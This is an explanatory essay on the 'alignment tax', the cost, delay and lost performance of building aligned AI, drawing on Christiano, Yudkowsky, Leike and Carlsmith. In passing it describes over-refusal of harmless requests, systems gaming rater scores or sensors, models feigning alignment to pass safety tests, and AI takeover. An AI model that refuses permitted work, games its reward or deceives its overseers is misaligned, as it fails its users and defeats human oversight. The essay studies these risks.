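# The alignment tax: measuring the difficulty of AI alignment by what safe systems cost

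## What is the alignment tax, and where did the idea come from?

Suppose a company has an AI model it could release today. It could instead spend six months training the model further so that it stops misleading users and declines to help build weapons, and run a second model beside it to check its answers. The later product would be safer, but it would cost more to run and reach customers six months later, and it might do slightly worse at the work they pay for. AI safety researchers call this combination of added expense, delay and lost performance the alignment tax (some write "safety tax"), and its size is one measure of how hard alignment is.

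On the podcast AXRP in 2021, the researcher Paul Christiano said that by alignment he means intent alignment, meaning that the AI is trying to do what its user wants it to do. By this definition, an aligned system can still misread an instruction or fail at a hard task, and a very capable system can be misaligned. So the money a company spends on making a model better at its job isn't part of the tax. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, a 2026 paper, describes a different usage, in which a system is aligned when it reliably carries out the tasks users give it. Under that definition, alignment and capability are nearly the same work, so there could hardly be a tax.

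The alignment tax is the performance, money or time a developer gives up by building an aligned system instead of the unaligned baseline. That baseline is the system the developer could build with the same knowledge and resources if it ignored alignment. An aligned system is competitive when its tax is small enough that rivals gain little by ignoring alignment.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. Post-training is all later training, including most safety training. Inference compute is the computing that a company uses to run the finished model. In the example above, the six months of further work are post-training, and the second model that checks answers adds to inference compute.

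The reference page on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for technical alignment research, describes two extremes. With no tax, an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. With the maximum tax, aligning the system destroys all of its performance. Developers must choose between an unaligned AI and no benefit from AI, which makes alignment impossible in practice even if someone knows how to do it. According to the page, the truth probably lies somewhere in between. This scale covers only performance, so a model that performs just as well but arrives two years late because of alignment work would count as untaxed, even though a less careful rival might have taken the market by then.

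### Yudkowsky's estimate of the delay

The worry is older than the term "alignment tax". Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*, printed a project summary in which Christiano, then a PhD student at Berkeley, wrote that meaningful human control over AI systems becomes "increasingly limiting and expensive" as the systems become more capable.

In February 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put a number on part of the alignment tax. In Arbital's *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, he asked readers to vote on a proposition comparing two projects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the whole range of human intellectual work. Both projects have access to the same ideas about building AGI and to similar computing power. One hurries where it can but stays careful enough to keep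 its chance of success above 25%. The other takes every possible shortcut and ends with an unaligned superintelligence. Yudkowsky claimed that the careful project would ordinarily need at least 50% more serial time or two more years, whichever is less. Serial time is the time taken by steps that must happen one after another, which a bigger staff cannot shorten.

Because the smaller figure applies, the claim is more modest than "50% longer" for long projects. If a project that cuts corners takes two years, the careful project needs at least three. If it takes four years, both rules give at least six. If it takes ten, the two-year rule applies and the careful project needs at least twelve, which is only 20% longer.

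The careful project can also have nearly a three-in-four chance of failing and still qualify, so the extra time provides only a chance of an aligned AI. The reckless project produces a superintelligence without limits, while the careful one produces an "aligned advanced AI" that may well be able to do less. Yudkowsky counts only the delay, so any loss of capability would be in addition to it.

He was writing for people who accepted the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an AI's intelligence doesn't determine its goals, but doubted that alignment would take much longer. He argues largely from ordinary engineering experience. Engineers do a great deal of extra checking on a space probe that nobody can repair after launch. NASA wrote almost bug-free code for some projects, at what he says was 100 times the usual cost per line. He also thinks people habitually underestimate new problems in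 AI, and cites the story that two undergraduates were once assigned computer vision as a summer project.

Yudkowsky then lists delays he expects in the AI project itself. The careful team has to build separate systems to inspect the first one. It has to wait for people to approve the AI's major actions, which limits how fast it can move. When something surprising happens, it stops to find out why, while the reckless team would try patches until the system seemed to work. It also has to do by hand some work that the reckless team could leave to a self-improving AI. Yudkowsky does not think the argument depends much on his particular list, because anyone with a concrete plan for alignment will have some list of time-consuming precautions.

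The 50% is a judgement, not a measurement, and the examples mix money with time. NASA's factor of 100 is a cost per line, and a team can spend far more per line without taking proportionally longer. The examples do support a general expectation that software takes longer to build when it must work the first time, under conditions nobody can fully test in advance. Whatever the exact figure, Yudkowsky's point holds that alignment could be easy in theory and still slow development in practice, which matters in a race. An EA Forum post, *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead*, starts from the same premise about development time and concludes that humanity needs a safety-conscious group with a large enough advantage in resources to hope for more than a year of lead (the time by which one developer is ahead of the next).

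### Christiano's three demands and his benchmark

In the same month, Christiano took up the added cost that Yudkowsky had estimated and asked how small it would have to be for developers to use alignment methods. He argued that alignment research should seek solutions that are competitive in this sense, as well as secure and scalable.

He called a method *secure* if it would work even in the least convenient world, as if nature were an adversary looking for its weak points. To establish this, researchers need argument and analysis as well as evidence that a system behaves well most of the time. He hoped that an AI would never respond to a bad input by actively trying to hurt people, at least while people physically control the hardware and the training, but he did not ask for it to perform well in every case.

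A *scalable* method keeps working just as well when the underlying learning becomes much more powerful. Christiano's example of a method that isn't scalable is training a system on an imperfect reward function, the formula that scores its behaviour. The flaws may do little harm while the system is weak, but they are likely to matter once it becomes sophisticated, unless the reward function improves along with it.

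*Competitive* is the demand from which the tax follows most directly. Avoiding an unsafe AI is easy, Christiano observed, because one can always build a spreadsheet instead, and the only question is how much one has to sacrifice. Ideally the answer is nothing: the safe AI is as efficient and capable as the best AI anyone could build by any means, without much more data or computing and without ruling out useful techniques. His more exact criterion leaves some room. Let $R$ be the resources that go into an AI system and $A(R)$ the part that goes to alignment research and to the overhead of running the system safely. Christiano would call a strategy a success if

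$$\frac{A(R)}{R} \to 0$$

as systems become more powerful. The bill for alignment may keep growing, so long as it grows more slowly than everything else. If it grew with the square root of $R$, for instance, alignment would take 10 units out of 100 and later 100 units out of 10,000, so that its share would fall from 10% to 1%.

Christiano gave two reasons for setting the bar so high. First, researchers can tell fairly easily whether a method is plausibly competitive, but when it isn't, they find it very hard to tell how far it falls short and tend to be too optimistic. Second, no developer can adopt an uncompetitive method alone, because the most efficient systems would then come from whoever accepts the largest risk of catastrophe. Preventing that would take domestic regulation and international agreement. He did expect society to give up some efficiency for alignment, but coordination becomes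 harder the more it has to give up.

These demands may be stricter than a good outcome requires. Researchers could spend years failing to meet them, without proving that they cannot be met, while the systems people actually build never fail catastrophically, for reasons nobody can demonstrate. Christiano granted that the demands might be infeasible, but thought it would still be worth understanding exactly why, to prepare for a world without a fully satisfying solution.

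To avoid fooling himself about competitiveness, Christiano liked to have in mind a particular dangerous AI that a safe one would have to match. In March 2018 he described one with a component that chooses actions and another that estimates how promising a situation is. Both learn by roughly the method of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, which searches through many possible sequences of moves. A third component predicts what the system will observe next. People score sequences of actions and predicted observations, and the system learns from those scores what to aim for. Christiano thought such a system could plausibly outcompete humans decisively if its networks were powerful enough.

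He also thought it was unsafe. A search strong enough to find whatever people rate most highly can find ways to make the sensors show a good world, which is often easier than making the world good. The component that chooses actions might also learn goals that merely correlated with high scores during training, and pursue them afterwards. His aim was a version nearly as good as this benchmark that does nothing terrible. The further researchers fall short of that aim, the stronger the pressure on everyone to give up on aligned AI and accept the risk. The size of the tax also depends on the choice of benchmark, since almost any safe design compares well with a weak unaligned system.

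### Paying the tax or reducing it

The phrase seems to date from 2019. Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* traces it to a talk Christiano gave that August at the EA Global conference in San Francisco, and reports that he attributed the idea to Yudkowsky. In the talk, Christiano described the tax as the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". Wiktionary is user-edited, so it is weak evidence for a first use, and someone may well have used the phrase earlier.

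That October, Christiano shared the talk's overview slide in *AI alignment landscape* (paulfchristiano, 2019). The slide splits the task of making AI go well into making it aligned, making it competent and coping with its effects on the world. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah pointed out in a comment that the tax appears only under alignment. He expected coping with AI's effects to take extra work too, though perhaps not technical work, and guessed that Christiano had left that work out for lack of space.

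Both the Alignment Forum page and the EA Forum's *Alignment tax* credit Christiano with distinguishing two responses, paying the tax and reducing it. To get the tax paid, advocates can persuade individual companies or governments to accept it, or help groups of them agree to accept it together. Technical research can reduce the tax in two ways. Researchers can take a kind of algorithm that is already easy to align, perhaps because people can read its beliefs and decisions, and improve it until it is competitive with the alternatives. Or they can take the algorithms that developers already use and find aligned versions with a low tax.

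A developer builds the aligned system if the tax is no more than that developer is willing to pay, and either response can make that true. Suppose alignment adds 30% to the cost of a system and the developer will accept 10%. The developer would build the aligned system if research brought the tax down to 8%, or if an agreement among rivals made each of them willing to accept 30%. The two responses can also be combined, with research lowering the tax to 20% and an agreement making developers willing to pay 20%.

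### From a strategic idea to a test score

Researchers who train language models soon gave the term a narrower meaning that they could measure. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Amanda Askell and colleagues described the worry that aligned models may be weaker than "raw or unaligned models". They tested this by running the same evaluations with and without a prompt that told the model to be helpful, honest and harmless. They headed the discussion "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses" because alignment can improve or worsen performance. The tax is negative when alignment work makes a system more useful or cheaper.

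*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) gives the narrow version as a formula:

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}})$$

Here $\Phi$ is a score on a set of general tests, $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ is the model after pretraining and $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ is the same model after safety training. If the score falls from 70 to 66, the tax is 4 points. This is easy to compute, but it changes the baseline to the raw pretrained model, which is usually not the best unaligned system available. A developer who didn't care about alignment would still post-train the model to make it more useful, so comparing against the pretrained model can make the tax look too small.

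The formula also doesn't measure how much safety the model gained in exchange for the 4 points. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) addresses this by first fixing a safety target, which consists of a test and a tolerance for each category of risk. The tax is then the capability a model loses in reaching that target, measured either as a drop in test scores or as the amount of training compute equivalent to that drop. A method that loses 2 points but misses the target therefore doesn't count as having a lower tax than one that loses 4 points and meets it.

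## In what units can the tax be measured?

Yudkowsky counted the alignment tax in months, Christiano counted it as a share of resources, and researchers who test language models count it in benchmark points. Jan Leike, then working on alignment at OpenAI, treats these as separate taxes in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. He defines the *performance tax* as what a model loses on useful tasks compared with an unaligned baseline. The *development tax* is the effort and expense of aligning the model, including researchers' time, computing and pay for the people who rate its answers. The *delay tax*, which he calls the "time-to-deployment tax", is the calendar time it takes to turn a pretrained model into a sufficiently aligned one.

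Leike's figures for development and delay come from InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 that the company trained to follow instructions. He guesses that InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3. The work took about nine months, because many steps had to happen in order. Staff collected prompts and example answers and trained the model on them. Then they collected human judgements of which answers were better, trained a second model to predict those judgements, used its predictions to train the first model further, and had people evaluate the result. By the time he wrote, OpenAI could reuse enough code and data to repeat the process in about three months. Some of that time and money isn't a tax, because the best unaligned system would need similar post-training.

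It is also unclear whose work to count. Leike suggests that the development tax on AGI could include the work of the whole alignment research community. He would exclude most of that work from the tax on today's models, which don't need a solution that works at every level of capability.

### How the taxes relate to competitiveness

Kokotajlo (2020) had already drawn a similar division in *Three kinds of competitiveness* by comparing a system with its rivals. A system is performance-competitive to the extent that it does the relevant tasks at least as well as its rivals. It is cost-competitive to the extent that it costs less than they do to build or operate, and date-competitive if developers can create it before its rivals or not much later.

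Performance and date closely match two of Leike's taxes. Cost only partly matches the development tax, because Kokotajlo also counts the cost of running the system. For example, having a second model check every answer makes a system less cost-competitive, but it is not a development expense. A commenter on *Three Kinds of Competitiveness* argues that a developer can sustain a high building cost more easily than a high running cost, which it has to keep paying.

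Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, uses only two criteria. A proposal has training competitiveness if a team with a reasonable lead could carry it out without losing that lead. It has performance competitiveness if the finished system could do the jobs people want advanced AI for. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) keeps both criteria but calls the first "implementation competitiveness". In the comments on the LessWrong copy of Kokotajlo's post, Hubinger said that training competitiveness roughly combines Kokotajlo's cost and date competitiveness. He liked his own version because researchers can use it to see what to fix. They need a better training process if a proposal fails the first criterion, and a better objective if it fails the second.

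| What the developer gives up | Leike | Kokotajlo | Hubinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on useful tasks | Performance tax | Performance | Performance |
| Staff, data and computing to build the system | Development tax | Cost | Training |
| Extra computing whenever the system runs | Performance tax, if it makes up for lost performance | Cost | No clear place |
| Calendar time | Delay tax | Date | Training |

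Kokotajlo accepted Hubinger's mapping on the assumption that running costs would matter much less than the cost of creating a system. That assumption looks weaker now. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day at list prices in October 2026. If a safer version of those agents needed 30% more computing, the same use would cost $720 more a day.

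### Lost performance as extra computing

A drop of four points on a test means little to a company deciding what to sell, so Leike proposes a conversion. Suppose an unaligned model reaches performance $Z$ on some capability and the aligned model reaches only $Z'$. If the aligned model needs $T$% more inference compute to get back up to $Z$, the tax is $T$%. Writing $C$ for the compute each model needs to reach $Z$,

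$$T = 100\% \times \left(\frac{C_{\text{aligned}}}{C_{\text{unaligned}}} - 1\right)$$

One way to use extra compute is best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the model writes $n$ answers and a scoring method picks the best. If the aligned model has to use best-of-2 on every task to match the unaligned one, it uses twice the compute, and the tax is 100%.

Leike's second example is a model that needs best-of-4 on a tenth of its tasks. He multiplies 4 by 10% and gets a tax of 40%, but his own rule gives 30%. The unaligned model would also have written one answer to each of those tasks, so only three of the four are extra, and $3 \times 10\% = 30\%$. By his calculation, best-of-2 on every task would be a 200% tax instead of 100%. He follows the rule elsewhere in the same post, where he imagines a 1,000% tax raising the cost of automated alignment research from 1% of a new system's development budget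 to 11%.

The conversion works only if more computing can recover what the model lost. Suppose the unaligned model solves 70 tasks out of 100 and the aligned model solves 60. If the aligned model has a 60% chance of success on every attempt at every task, and a perfect checker that uses no computing detects its failures, it can retry the tasks it failed. It needs ten more successes, which takes about 17 extra attempts, so the tax is about 17%. But a benchmark would show the same ten-point drop if the aligned model always solved the same 60 tasks and never solved the other 40, perhaps because safety training removed some knowledge. In that case, no number of extra attempts would help, and there would be no finite tax.

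Even when the percentage is correct, whether the tax is acceptable depends on how the system is used. Leike thinks a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a market where customers can easily switch to a cheaper rival. For automated alignment research, which doesn't have to compete for customers, he thinks a tenfold or even hundredfold tax could be acceptable, depending on how much work the systems need to do.

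The tax in dollars also changes over time. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarises research finding that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices fell for any earlier transformative technology. If the aligned system and its rival both cost a tenth as much next year, a 30% tax will also be a tenth as large in dollars, but the aligned system will still cost 30% more.

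### Delay as lost capability

A delayed system falls behind in capability because rivals keep improving. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, a score of 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, 150. Epoch AI fitted a straight line through the scores of 13 record-setting reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. In another analysis, it put the pace at about 15 points a year since April 2024.

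At those rates, a three-month delay sets a developer back about 4 points. In early March 2026, the leading model on Epoch's list was GPT-5.4 Pro, at 158.6. By 9 June it was Claude Fable 5, at 162.5. So a developer who had a model as good as GPT-5.4 Pro in March and spent three months aligning it would have released it about 4 points behind the leader. At this pace, a delay of nine months, which is how long InstructGPT took, would leave a developer about 11 points behind.

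The same rate converts lost performance into time. A model that loses one index point to safety training is about 25 days further behind. But researchers usually publish losses on individual tests, so they would have to rescore the model on the whole index before using this rate.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, provides another exchange rate. It measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model can complete half the time, where length means how long the task takes a person. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time in METR's original chart as four months. Three months of delay then costs a factor of

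$$2^{3/4} \approx 1.7$$

If the delayed model has a horizon of 10 hours when it comes out, the best rival would have a horizon of about 17 hours. METR updated the chart in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports a doubling time of 3.6 months from the update, which would raise the ratio between the two horizons from about 1.7 to about 1.8.

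These conversions assume that after finishing a model, the developer works only on aligning it. If its staff can also make the model more capable during those three months, the developer loses less than 4 points. The delay stays at three months if the developer trains the next model while aligning the current one, but grows by three months with each generation if the next model has to wait.

They also assume a constant pace, but the pace may be rising. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on its release in November 2026. Epoch's trend line had pointed to about 168 for that week. This is only one model, and its score is just inside Epoch's forecast range.

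Evidence from inside Anthropic suggests a larger change. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated from internal data that the company's models were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If Epoch's index sped up by the same factor, three months would equal about 7 points, or about 5 to 11 across METR's range. Outsiders can't check the estimate properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful.

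Both exchange rates rely heavily on tasks whose answers are easy to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found faster progress on three of four measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, and warned that other work may not have sped up as much. One task in METR's November update was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful, Newsroom America reports. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that the tasks AI can handle in real work at OpenAI are shorter than METR's chart implies, and that their length is growing much more slowly. If he is right, the developer would lose less practical usefulness from a delay than a factor of 1.7 suggests.

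OpenAI's internal figures can be used to roughly convert months into success rates on real work. The company estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026. If the rise was steady, the rate increased by about 10 percentage points every three months. This is probably closer to what a customer would notice than 4 points on an index, but it relies on one company's estimates for its own research.

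### What benchmark scores leave out

Benchmarks can make the performance tax look too high or too low. A pretrained model may be capable of answering a question and still be awkward to use, because it continues the text it is given instead of responding helpfully. Leike says that InstructGPT at first did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of question answering and translation. Yet when people compared answers to prompts from OpenAI's public testing page, they on average preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to a GPT-3 with 175 billion. For these users, the performance tax was clearly negative.

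Over-refusal, where a model declines harmless requests because of safety training or filters, causes the opposite error. Most capability tests consist of questions that no filter would block, so a model could keep its full score and still refuse ordinary questions from a toxicologist or a security engineer. Leike notes that the human comparisons of InstructGPT also left out the effect of content restrictions. His conversion into compute doesn't help much either, since a model that refuses a request will often refuse it again on a second attempt.

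Leike's example is DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with stricter safety measures than its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. The measures made it harder to use for some legitimate purposes, and the competitors became more widely used. Leike cautions that the products differed in other ways, so nobody can say how many users DALL·E 2 lost because of its safety measures. To measure this part of the tax, a developer would have to send the model real, legitimate requests with and without the restrictions and count how often users got what they needed.

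### Adding the taxes together

Suppose a developer finds that alignment adds 30% to the computing its model needs, costs $50 million to carry out and delays release by three months. The developer can express the $50 million as a percentage of running costs only if it knows how much people will use the model. This development tax adds 5% if customers use $1 billion worth of computing over the model's life, but 50% if they use $100 million worth. The three-month delay is even harder to convert into money, because its cost depends on what rivals release in the meantime.

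In the comments on Kokotajlo's post, Christiano wrote that a single number can usually cover both performance and cost, because people can normally trade one for the other. He therefore describes a system as competitive with some percentage of overhead. Even nuclear weapons can be compared this way, by asking how much more an equally destructive conventional bombing campaign would cost. He trusted such comparisons mainly for small steps of about 10%, because nobody knows what it would mean to spend a thousand times more on an older technology without wasting most of it.

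Kokotajlo replied that the exchange rate depends on what the competition is about. He suggested that in an ordinary economic contest, doubling a system's intelligence might be worth as much as cutting its price to a quarter, while in a struggle for power between a few factions, it might be worth as much as cutting the price to a hundredth. A loss of intelligence that is a moderate tax in the first case would then be ruinous in the second. He preferred to give separate figures for the extra computing and the extra capability it produces.

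OpenAI's survey of its researchers shows how rough such exchange rates are, even within one company. To keep their best coding agents for three months, the researchers said they would give up a median of 30% of their team's computing. When asked separately about staff, they gave a median of 40%. Taken literally, these answers make 30% of the computing worth as much as 40% of the staff, but the questions were hypothetical, and researchers at another company with more chips or fewer staff would probably answer differently.

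The same loss can also be counted twice. If a developer pays for 30% more computing and the model recovers its lost performance, the original drop in test scores is no longer a separate part of the tax. Hiring more people may shorten the delay, which moves some of the tax from time to money, but only for work that they can do in parallel. Kokotajlo suspected that cost and delay also tend to trade off across methods, since some well-specified methods need enormous amounts of computing, while vaguer ones need less but require a long period of adjustment and testing.

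Hubinger's training competitiveness avoids part of the problem because it compares the burden with the developer's lead, which requires no common price. After a three-month delay, a developer with a one-year lead would still be nine months ahead, but one with a two-month lead would be a month behind.

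## How does this differ from asking whether alignment can be done at all?

Hubinger evaluates a proposal on four components. Two concern competitiveness, and the other two concern whether the AI would be aligned. Outer alignment means that a model that pursued its training objective would do what people want. Inner alignment means that training produces a model that does pursue that objective. A proposal could have both kinds of alignment and still be so expensive that nobody uses it.

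People who call alignment hard may doubt that any method can produce an aligned system, which is a technical question, or they may think that such a method would cost too much for a developer with competitors, which is an economic question.

### Four possible situations

Suppose developers will accept an aligned system that costs up to 10% more to run than the unaligned baseline.

| Situation | Technical question | Economic question |
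|---|---|---|
| A method works and adds 2% | Solved | Easy |
| A method works but adds 300% | Solved | Hard |
| Nobody knows a method | Hard | Hard, but with no price to quote |
| A method works and adds 2%, but developers skip it | Solved | Easy |

InstructGPT nearly fit the first row, though only for the limited aim of following instructions. Users preferred it to a much larger model without the extra training, so OpenAI had little reason to sell the larger model.

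If an alignment method added 300% to the cost of an AI system, researchers could truthfully say they had solved alignment. Companies would still build unaligned systems, because any company that used the method would pay four times as much as its rivals for the same work. A developer without rivals might use it anyway.

If nobody knows how to align an AI, a company can't do it even if it is willing to pay ten times the normal cost. The scale on the Alignment Forum page would count this as the maximum tax, but a developer can always reach that maximum by not building the AI. The scale therefore doesn't distinguish between having a method that ruins performance and having no method at all. Researchers who have such a method can try to improve it, while those without one still have to find one or look for a way around the problem. Hubinger mentions a few, such as switching to a kind of AI that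 is easier to make safe, or persuading the world not to build advanced AI.

In the last row, alignment is easy by both definitions, but the world gets unaligned AI anyway. Someone who thinks the risk is zero has no reason to accept even a 2% tax. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, his reply to Yudkowsky's essay *AGI Ruin*, Christiano agrees that catastrophically risky AI could arrive soon without any strong consensus that it is dangerous, and that even with a consensus the world might well respond unproductively. In *Desiderata for AI alignment*, he also allows that some people might prefer unaligned AI, in which case no reduction in the tax would win them over.

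### The case for asking about the price

While working at OpenAI, Christiano said in an interview that competitive pressure "in some sense, is the only reason there's a problem". If everyone's property were completely secure, he argued, a cautious group could keep what it had and develop AI as slowly as it liked. In the real world, whoever develops technology faster tends to get a larger share of the resources. A country ten years ahead of another would probably expand into space first and claim more of its resources, even if the two never fought.

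Developers don't yet know how to build an AI that is both as effective as possible and reliably beneficial, so they have to trade one against the other, and competition pushes them towards effectiveness. If an aligned AI were just as effective as an unaligned one, the same pressure would do much less damage. This is why Christiano cares so much about the size of the gap in effectiveness between the two.

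However, "the only reason" overstates his own view. He added that people would still want nicer things next year even if nobody rushed them, and that many would deploy AI as soon as it was practical. He guessed that the problem might be a third as large without competition. That remaining third fits the economic view fairly well, since an impatient developer has reason to avoid delay even if it has no rivals.

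Another problem with asking only whether alignment is possible is that the answer is probably yes, which doesn't help much. Among all the programs that could exist, some are almost certainly both aligned and efficient. Even a proof that one design cannot be aligned would leave people free to hope for another. It seems more likely that aligned systems will be possible but take more work, because their designs may be more complicated, and so harder to maintain and protect from attackers, and because developers may risk losing the alignment each time they revise the system. A yes-or-no answer can't reflect this extra work. If researchers cut the tax from 300% to 30%, the answer stays "yes", but many more developers might use the method.

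### The case against it

Yudkowsky's 2017 proposition about development time was an estimate of part of the tax. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he is mostly worried instead that nobody will have a working method when the first dangerous system arrives.

He does not say that alignment is impossible. If a textbook arrived from a hundred years in the future, containing the simple ideas that turn out to work, he thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He compares the missing ideas to a change in neural networks, which pass numbers through many layers of simple functions. For decades most networks used a curved function called the sigmoid, which made it hard to train networks with many layers. Researchers later switched to

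$$f(x) = \max(0, x)$$

which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. It is simpler than the sigmoid and works much better. Using it costs essentially nothing, but the field took decades to find it and recognise its value.

If alignment is like this, the tax for using a method is a poor measure of the difficulty. The eventual tax might be close to zero, and developers could still build a catastrophic system because they didn't know what to do. Measurements taken today would also cover only current methods, which Yudkowsky expects to fail on much more capable systems.

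His standard for success is a system that can carry out some very powerful task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks researchers are not on course to achieve even that, because they have to succeed on the first attempt with a system that could kill everyone if unaligned.

Rivals matter in this argument too, but mainly because they create a deadline. Yudkowsky expects that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to. A weak, safe system doesn't help, since it can't stop any of them. He wants an aligned AI that can do one very large thing to prevent everyone else from building an unaligned one, and it would not have to match its rivals at every job. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano cares more about aligned AIs that can compete with unaligned ones, while the Machine Intelligence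 Research Institute is more willing to settle for an AI with very narrow capabilities.

A separate objection applies even to methods that exist, because researchers can't measure the tax without knowing that the resulting system is aligned. Suppose safety training lowers a model's performance by 2% and the model then passes every safety test. If it passes because it is aligned, the tax is 2%. But Yudkowsky expects sufficiently capable systems to be able to make themselves look aligned in order to deceive their programmers. If the model is doing that, 2% is only the performance lost in getting it to pass the tests. The tax could be much higher, and researchers couldn't work it out from the test results. Fixing a safety target in advance, as *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* does, doesn't solve this if the model can pass the tests that define the target without being aligned.

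The philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes in *What is it to solve the alignment problem? (Notes)* (2024) that, strictly speaking, success requires the AI to be safe but doesn't require anyone to verify that it is. So developers could succeed without ever knowing what the tax was, or record a very low tax shortly before a disaster.

### Pricing a method that nobody has found

Someone who prefers the economic view can reply that a missing method does have a price, in research time. LessWrong's copy of the Alignment Forum page already counts developers' time as part of the tax. If an unaligned system will be ready at time $t_{\text{unaligned}}$ and an aligned one at time $t_{\text{aligned}}$, the delay tax is

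$$D = \max(0,\; t_{\text{aligned}} - t_{\text{unaligned}})$$

Suppose developers could build an unaligned AGI in five years, but would need eight to build an aligned one because they first have to discover how. The delay tax is three years, which is too long for a developer with a two-year lead. If the discovery takes so long that the aligned system is 30 years away, the tax is 25 years. Yudkowsky's textbook would remove most of this delay. Much of the delay would also occur only once, because other developers can use the method after somebody publishes it.

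Nobody knows $t_{\text{aligned}}$. Researchers might think there is a 20% chance of having an aligned system within seven years, a 70% chance that it takes longer, and a 10% chance that they never find a method. That last 10% makes the average delay infinite, and so useless for planning. The developer with a two-year lead needs to know the 20%, which is its chance of having an aligned system before its rivals catch up. This is very close to Yudkowsky's question, because when the method is unknown, the alignment tax depends mostly on the chance of technical success before a deadline.

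Measuring difficulty in research time also leaves out part of Yudkowsky's argument. He thinks humanity would work out alignment if it had a hundred years and unlimited retries. He says that a deadline would be extremely dangerous even with safe retries, and that having a single critical try would be extremely dangerous even without a deadline. Extra years don't provide a second try, but they help to the extent that experiments on weaker systems reveal how stronger ones will behave. Yudkowsky expects many of the worst problems to appear only in the stronger systems.

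The two views probably differ mainly over whether lessons from today's models carry over to later ones. If they mostly do, more research time produces progress at a roughly predictable rate, and it makes sense to treat alignment as expensive. If they mostly don't, a developer could delay for ten years and be little safer at the end. In *Desiderata for AI alignment*, Christiano saw no fundamental obstacle to a method that is secure, competitive and scalable, and thought there was a significant chance of finding one, perhaps after weakening the demands slightly. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* complains that Yudkowsky's pessimism about every technical approach seems to depend on intuitions he hasn't spelled out. That makes the intuitions hard for others to check, though they may still be right.

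AI might also do much of the research, which would replace years of delay with spending on computing. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), builds on his earlier argument that people should try extremely hard to use AI labour to improve civilisation's ability to handle the alignment problem. If that worked, a method that would take human researchers 20 years to develop might take two. But the developer would need to trust the AIs' research or have some way of checking it, so this route lowers the alignment tax only after part of the problem is solved.

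### What a purely competitive standard leaves out

In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025), Carlsmith defines success without starting from a comparison with rivals. His first goal is to avoid a loss of control, in which AIs that seek power against the intentions of their designers and users become the dominant actors on the planet. His second is to gain access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI, meaning AI that is vastly better than human experts at nearly every mental task. In his sense, people solve the alignment problem if they achieve both goals while building superintelligent agents and becoming able to use those agents' main beneficial capabilities safely.

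He says "main benefits" to leave room for some loss. His 2024 notes give the example of AIs that run 10% slower. Leike thought a tax of that size might be prohibitive for a company in a competitive market, but if everyone's AI ran 10% slower, people would still get nearly all the same medicines and technologies, perhaps a little later.

Carlsmith also allows for the possibility that people never build the dangerous kind of AI. They might get most of the benefits from AIs that don't pursue goals of their own, or from large numbers of fast AIs only somewhat better than humans. He would call this avoiding the problem, and counts it as a victory if the benefits are large enough. If people stay safe but give up the main benefits, he calls the result "costly non-failure", and he would accept it if necessary. He considers losing control the worst result, whereas on the scale that runs from no tax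 to the maximum tax, the worst result is giving up AI altogether.

Competition still matters for staying in control. Carlsmith says people sometimes want "fully competitive safety", where a careful developer could keep up with even extremely reckless rivals all the way to the most powerful AI possible. That would require a tax close to zero. He asks only for "adequately competitive safety", where the tax is low enough, given the actual rivals, that nobody causes a loss of control. A 50% tax might be adequate if the only serious rivals are cautious or several years behind, but even 5% might be too high if one of them is reckless and a month behind.

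He adds that nearly every developer has a reason to avoid losing control. An unaligned superintelligence that takes over is no use to the company that built it, so the unaligned baseline is valuable only if the company keeps control. A developer who was certain of a takeover would accept almost any alignment tax to prevent it. Competitive pressure sways developers who doubt the danger or think the risk is worth taking. Better evidence of the danger could therefore make a reckless developer more careful even if the tax stayed the same.

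Solving the problem in Carlsmith's sense doesn't guarantee that the world stays in control afterwards, either. One developer might have a safe superintelligence when a rogue AI is already loose elsewhere, or when less careful rivals hold most of the power. His definition is meant to cover the technical part of the job. He hopes that safe superintelligent help would make the rest easier, including dealing with reckless developers and building the next generation of AI safely.

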